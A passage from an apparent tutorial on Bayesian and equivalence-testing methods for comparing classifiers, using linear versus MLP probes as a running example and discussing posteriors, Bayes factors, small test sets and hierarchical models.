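The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally plausible in advance. With a normal approximation, the posterior is then a bell curve centred on 1.4 points with a standard deviation of 0.97. It gives these probabilities:

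- The MLP is better: 93%.
- The difference is less than 2 points either way: 73%.
- The MLP leads by more than 2 points: 27%.
- The linear probe leads by more than 2 points: 0.02%.

Benavoli and colleagues call the range between −2 and 2 a "region of practical equivalence". It serves the same purpose as the equivalence margin and needs the same justification. They suggest declaring two classifiers equivalent if the probability that their difference lies in this region exceeds 95%, and declaring one practically better if its probability of leading by more than the margin exceeds 95%. Neither probability is close to 95% here, so the result is again inconclusive.

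The 27% also equals the p-value of the one-sided test against a 2-point lead for the MLP, and the 7% chance that the linear probe is better is half the two-sided p-value of 0.15. These matches always occur with a flat prior and a normal approximation. However, the p-value of 0.27 is the probability of observing a lead of 1.4 points or less if the true lead were exactly 2, while the posterior probability is about the true lead itself. The posterior probability is therefore a more direct answer, but it requires a prior, and a flat prior treats a 40-point lead as no less plausible than a 1-point lead.

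### Small test sets

The normal approximation is reasonable for 1,000 examples with 94 disagreements, but it can fail badly on small test sets. If two probes give the same answers on all 80 test statements, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and the probes pass an equivalence test with any margin. But finding no disagreements in 80 statements is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 3.7%.

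Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true value in evaluations of language models. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples. With 100 questions, normal 95% intervals for a single accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a flat prior both did well. For two models tested on the same small set of questions, every non-Bayesian method they tried, including the bootstrap, understated the uncertainty. They therefore recommend a Bayesian model that allows for the correlation between the two models' answers.

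The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same prior that their analysis assumed. Averaged over such draws, Bayesian 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time by construction. They also tried other distributions of true accuracy, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on the normal approximation.

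### Folds and datasets

For cross-validation, Benavoli and colleagues use a Bayesian version of Nadeau and Bengio's corrected t-test. With their prior, the posterior for the average difference is a t distribution with the same centre, width and degrees of freedom as in the corrected test. In the 10-fold example, the MLP led by an average of 2.5 points and the corrected p-value was 0.11. Under the posterior, the probability is 95% that the MLP is better, 64% that it leads by more than 2 points, and 36% that the difference is within 2 points.

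The Bayesian version uses the same rule of thumb to set the correlation between folds. If this correlation is set too low, the posterior is too narrow, whatever the prior.

With several datasets, Benavoli and colleagues prefer a hierarchical model, which has two levels:

*results on dataset i ~ normal(μᵢ, σᵢ)*, with correlated folds,

*μᵢ ~ t(μ₀, σ₀, ν)*.

Each dataset has its own true difference *μᵢ* and its own noise *σᵢ*. The true differences come from a common distribution with centre *μ₀* and spread *σ₀*, and *ν* controls how often a dataset's true difference is far from the rest. The Wilcoxon test uses only the average difference on each dataset, but this model also accounts for how reliable each average is. It pulls noisy extreme results towards the common centre and can predict the difference on a new dataset.

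Three of the pairs that Benavoli and colleagues compared show how little we can learn about equivalence from a p-value. The last column gives the share of posterior draws in which a difference of less than 1 point was the most probable outcome on a new dataset.

| Pair of classifiers | Wilcoxon p-value | Practically equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Two variants of naive Bayes | 0.654 | 1.00 |
| Naive Bayes and a decision tree | 0.463 | 0.01 |
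| A decision tree and its modified version | below 0.001 | 1.00 |

Neither of the first two differences is significant, but the first pair is practically equivalent and the second almost certainly isn't. Naive Bayes and the tree differ a good deal on individual datasets, and each does better on some of them. The modified tree differs consistently from the original, but by a negligible amount.

Benavoli and colleagues used 54 datasets to estimate how much the differences vary. A probing study with three datasets would have very little information about *σ₀*, so its conclusions would depend heavily on the prior. Like the Wilcoxon test, the model assumes that the datasets are independent.

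### Bayes factors and the choice of prior

Another Bayesian method compares the hypothesis that the difference is exactly zero with the hypothesis that it is not. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. "Not zero" does not predict anything by itself, so the researcher has to specify which differences it makes likely. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero, and its width can decide the result. For the lead of 1.4 points:

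| Standard deviation of the prior, in points | Bayes factor in favour of exact equality | Probability that the MLP is better | Probability that the difference is within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 85% | 97% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 92% | 75% |
| 20 | 7.3 | 93% | 73% |

The last two columns use the same bell curve without giving exact equality any special weight. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the Bayes factor favours equality by 7 to 1, while the posterior gives a 93% chance that the MLP is better. Under the hypothesis of a difference, the prior spreads its probability over leads of 10, 20 or 30 points, which the data contradict, so this hypothesis fits the data worse than a difference of zero does. Widening the prior increases the Bayes factor without limit, and a flat prior gives no usable Bayes factor.

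A narrow prior can affect the estimated difference a great deal, much more than a wide one does. In the first row, the probability of practical equivalence is 97%, enough to declare the probes equivalent, but the prior had already put it at 95% before any testing. Someone might defend this prior by pointing out that well-tuned linear and MLP probes have often scored within a point of each other, but readers who do not accept that argument have no reason to accept the 97%.

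Benavoli and colleagues prefer estimation to Bayes factors for comparing classifiers because it gives more information. They also argue that no two classifiers have exactly the same accuracy, which makes exact equality an odd hypothesis to test.

### Error rates or probabilities

Benavoli and colleagues want machine learning researchers to abandon significance tests. They argue that researchers want to know the probability that one method is better, which a p-value does not give. They also argue that with enough data, a test will reject equality however small the difference. On one dataset, comparing two classifiers gave a p-value of 0.077 with 15 cross-validation results and 0.048 with all 100, although the difference was too small to matter in practice.

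Most of this criticism applies to tests of exact equality. An equivalence test with a stated margin and an interval also separates large differences from trivial ones and lets a researcher conclude that two probes are practically the same. The remaining disagreement is about whether to report error rates or probabilities.

The argument for error rates is that they don't depend on anyone's prior. If two probes truly differ by 2 points or more, a valid equivalence test at the 5% level will wrongly declare them equivalent at most 5% of the time. Card and colleagues also defend significance tests because most comparisons in language research already take the form of a test against "no difference", and they think it is premature to discard the framework over its misuse.

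The argument for probabilities is that they can be used directly to make decisions. Benavoli and colleagues derive their 95% threshold by supposing that a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as no decision, so deciding is worthwhile only when the chance of error is below 1 in 20. In the running example, declaring the probes equivalent has a 27% chance of being wrong under a flat prior. That is too high if a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as none, but acceptable if it is 3 times as bad, which might be realistic for someone choosing between two detectors that take little compute.

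An equivalence test and a Bayesian analysis can disagree even with a flat prior. Suppose the observed difference is exactly zero, with a standard error of 1.1 points. The 90% confidence interval runs from −1.8 to 1.8, so the equivalence test succeeds with a margin of 2 points. But the posterior probability that the difference is within 2 points is only 93%, which is below the 95% threshold. The results differ because the Bayesian rule adds the probabilities that the difference lies beyond either margin, while the equivalence test checks each margin separately.

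Searching through many layers can cause a more serious disagreement. Benavoli and colleagues count it as an advantage that a posterior doesn't depend on how many comparisons the researcher planned. But suppose the linear probe and the MLP are equally accurate at all 32 layers of a model, and the layers' errors are independent. With a flat prior, there is a 56% chance that at least one layer will give the MLP a posterior probability above 97.5% of being better. The flat prior does not correct for choosing that layer afterwards. A hierarchical model that includes all the layers would pull the extreme result towards the others. Benavoli and colleagues suggest this kind of model for multiple comparisons but leave it to future work.

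Lakens regards equivalence tests and Bayesian analysis as complementary and suggests reporting both. For two probes on one test set, the difference between them and its standard error are enough to calculate both results. If a paper reports those two numbers, readers can apply their own margin or prior.
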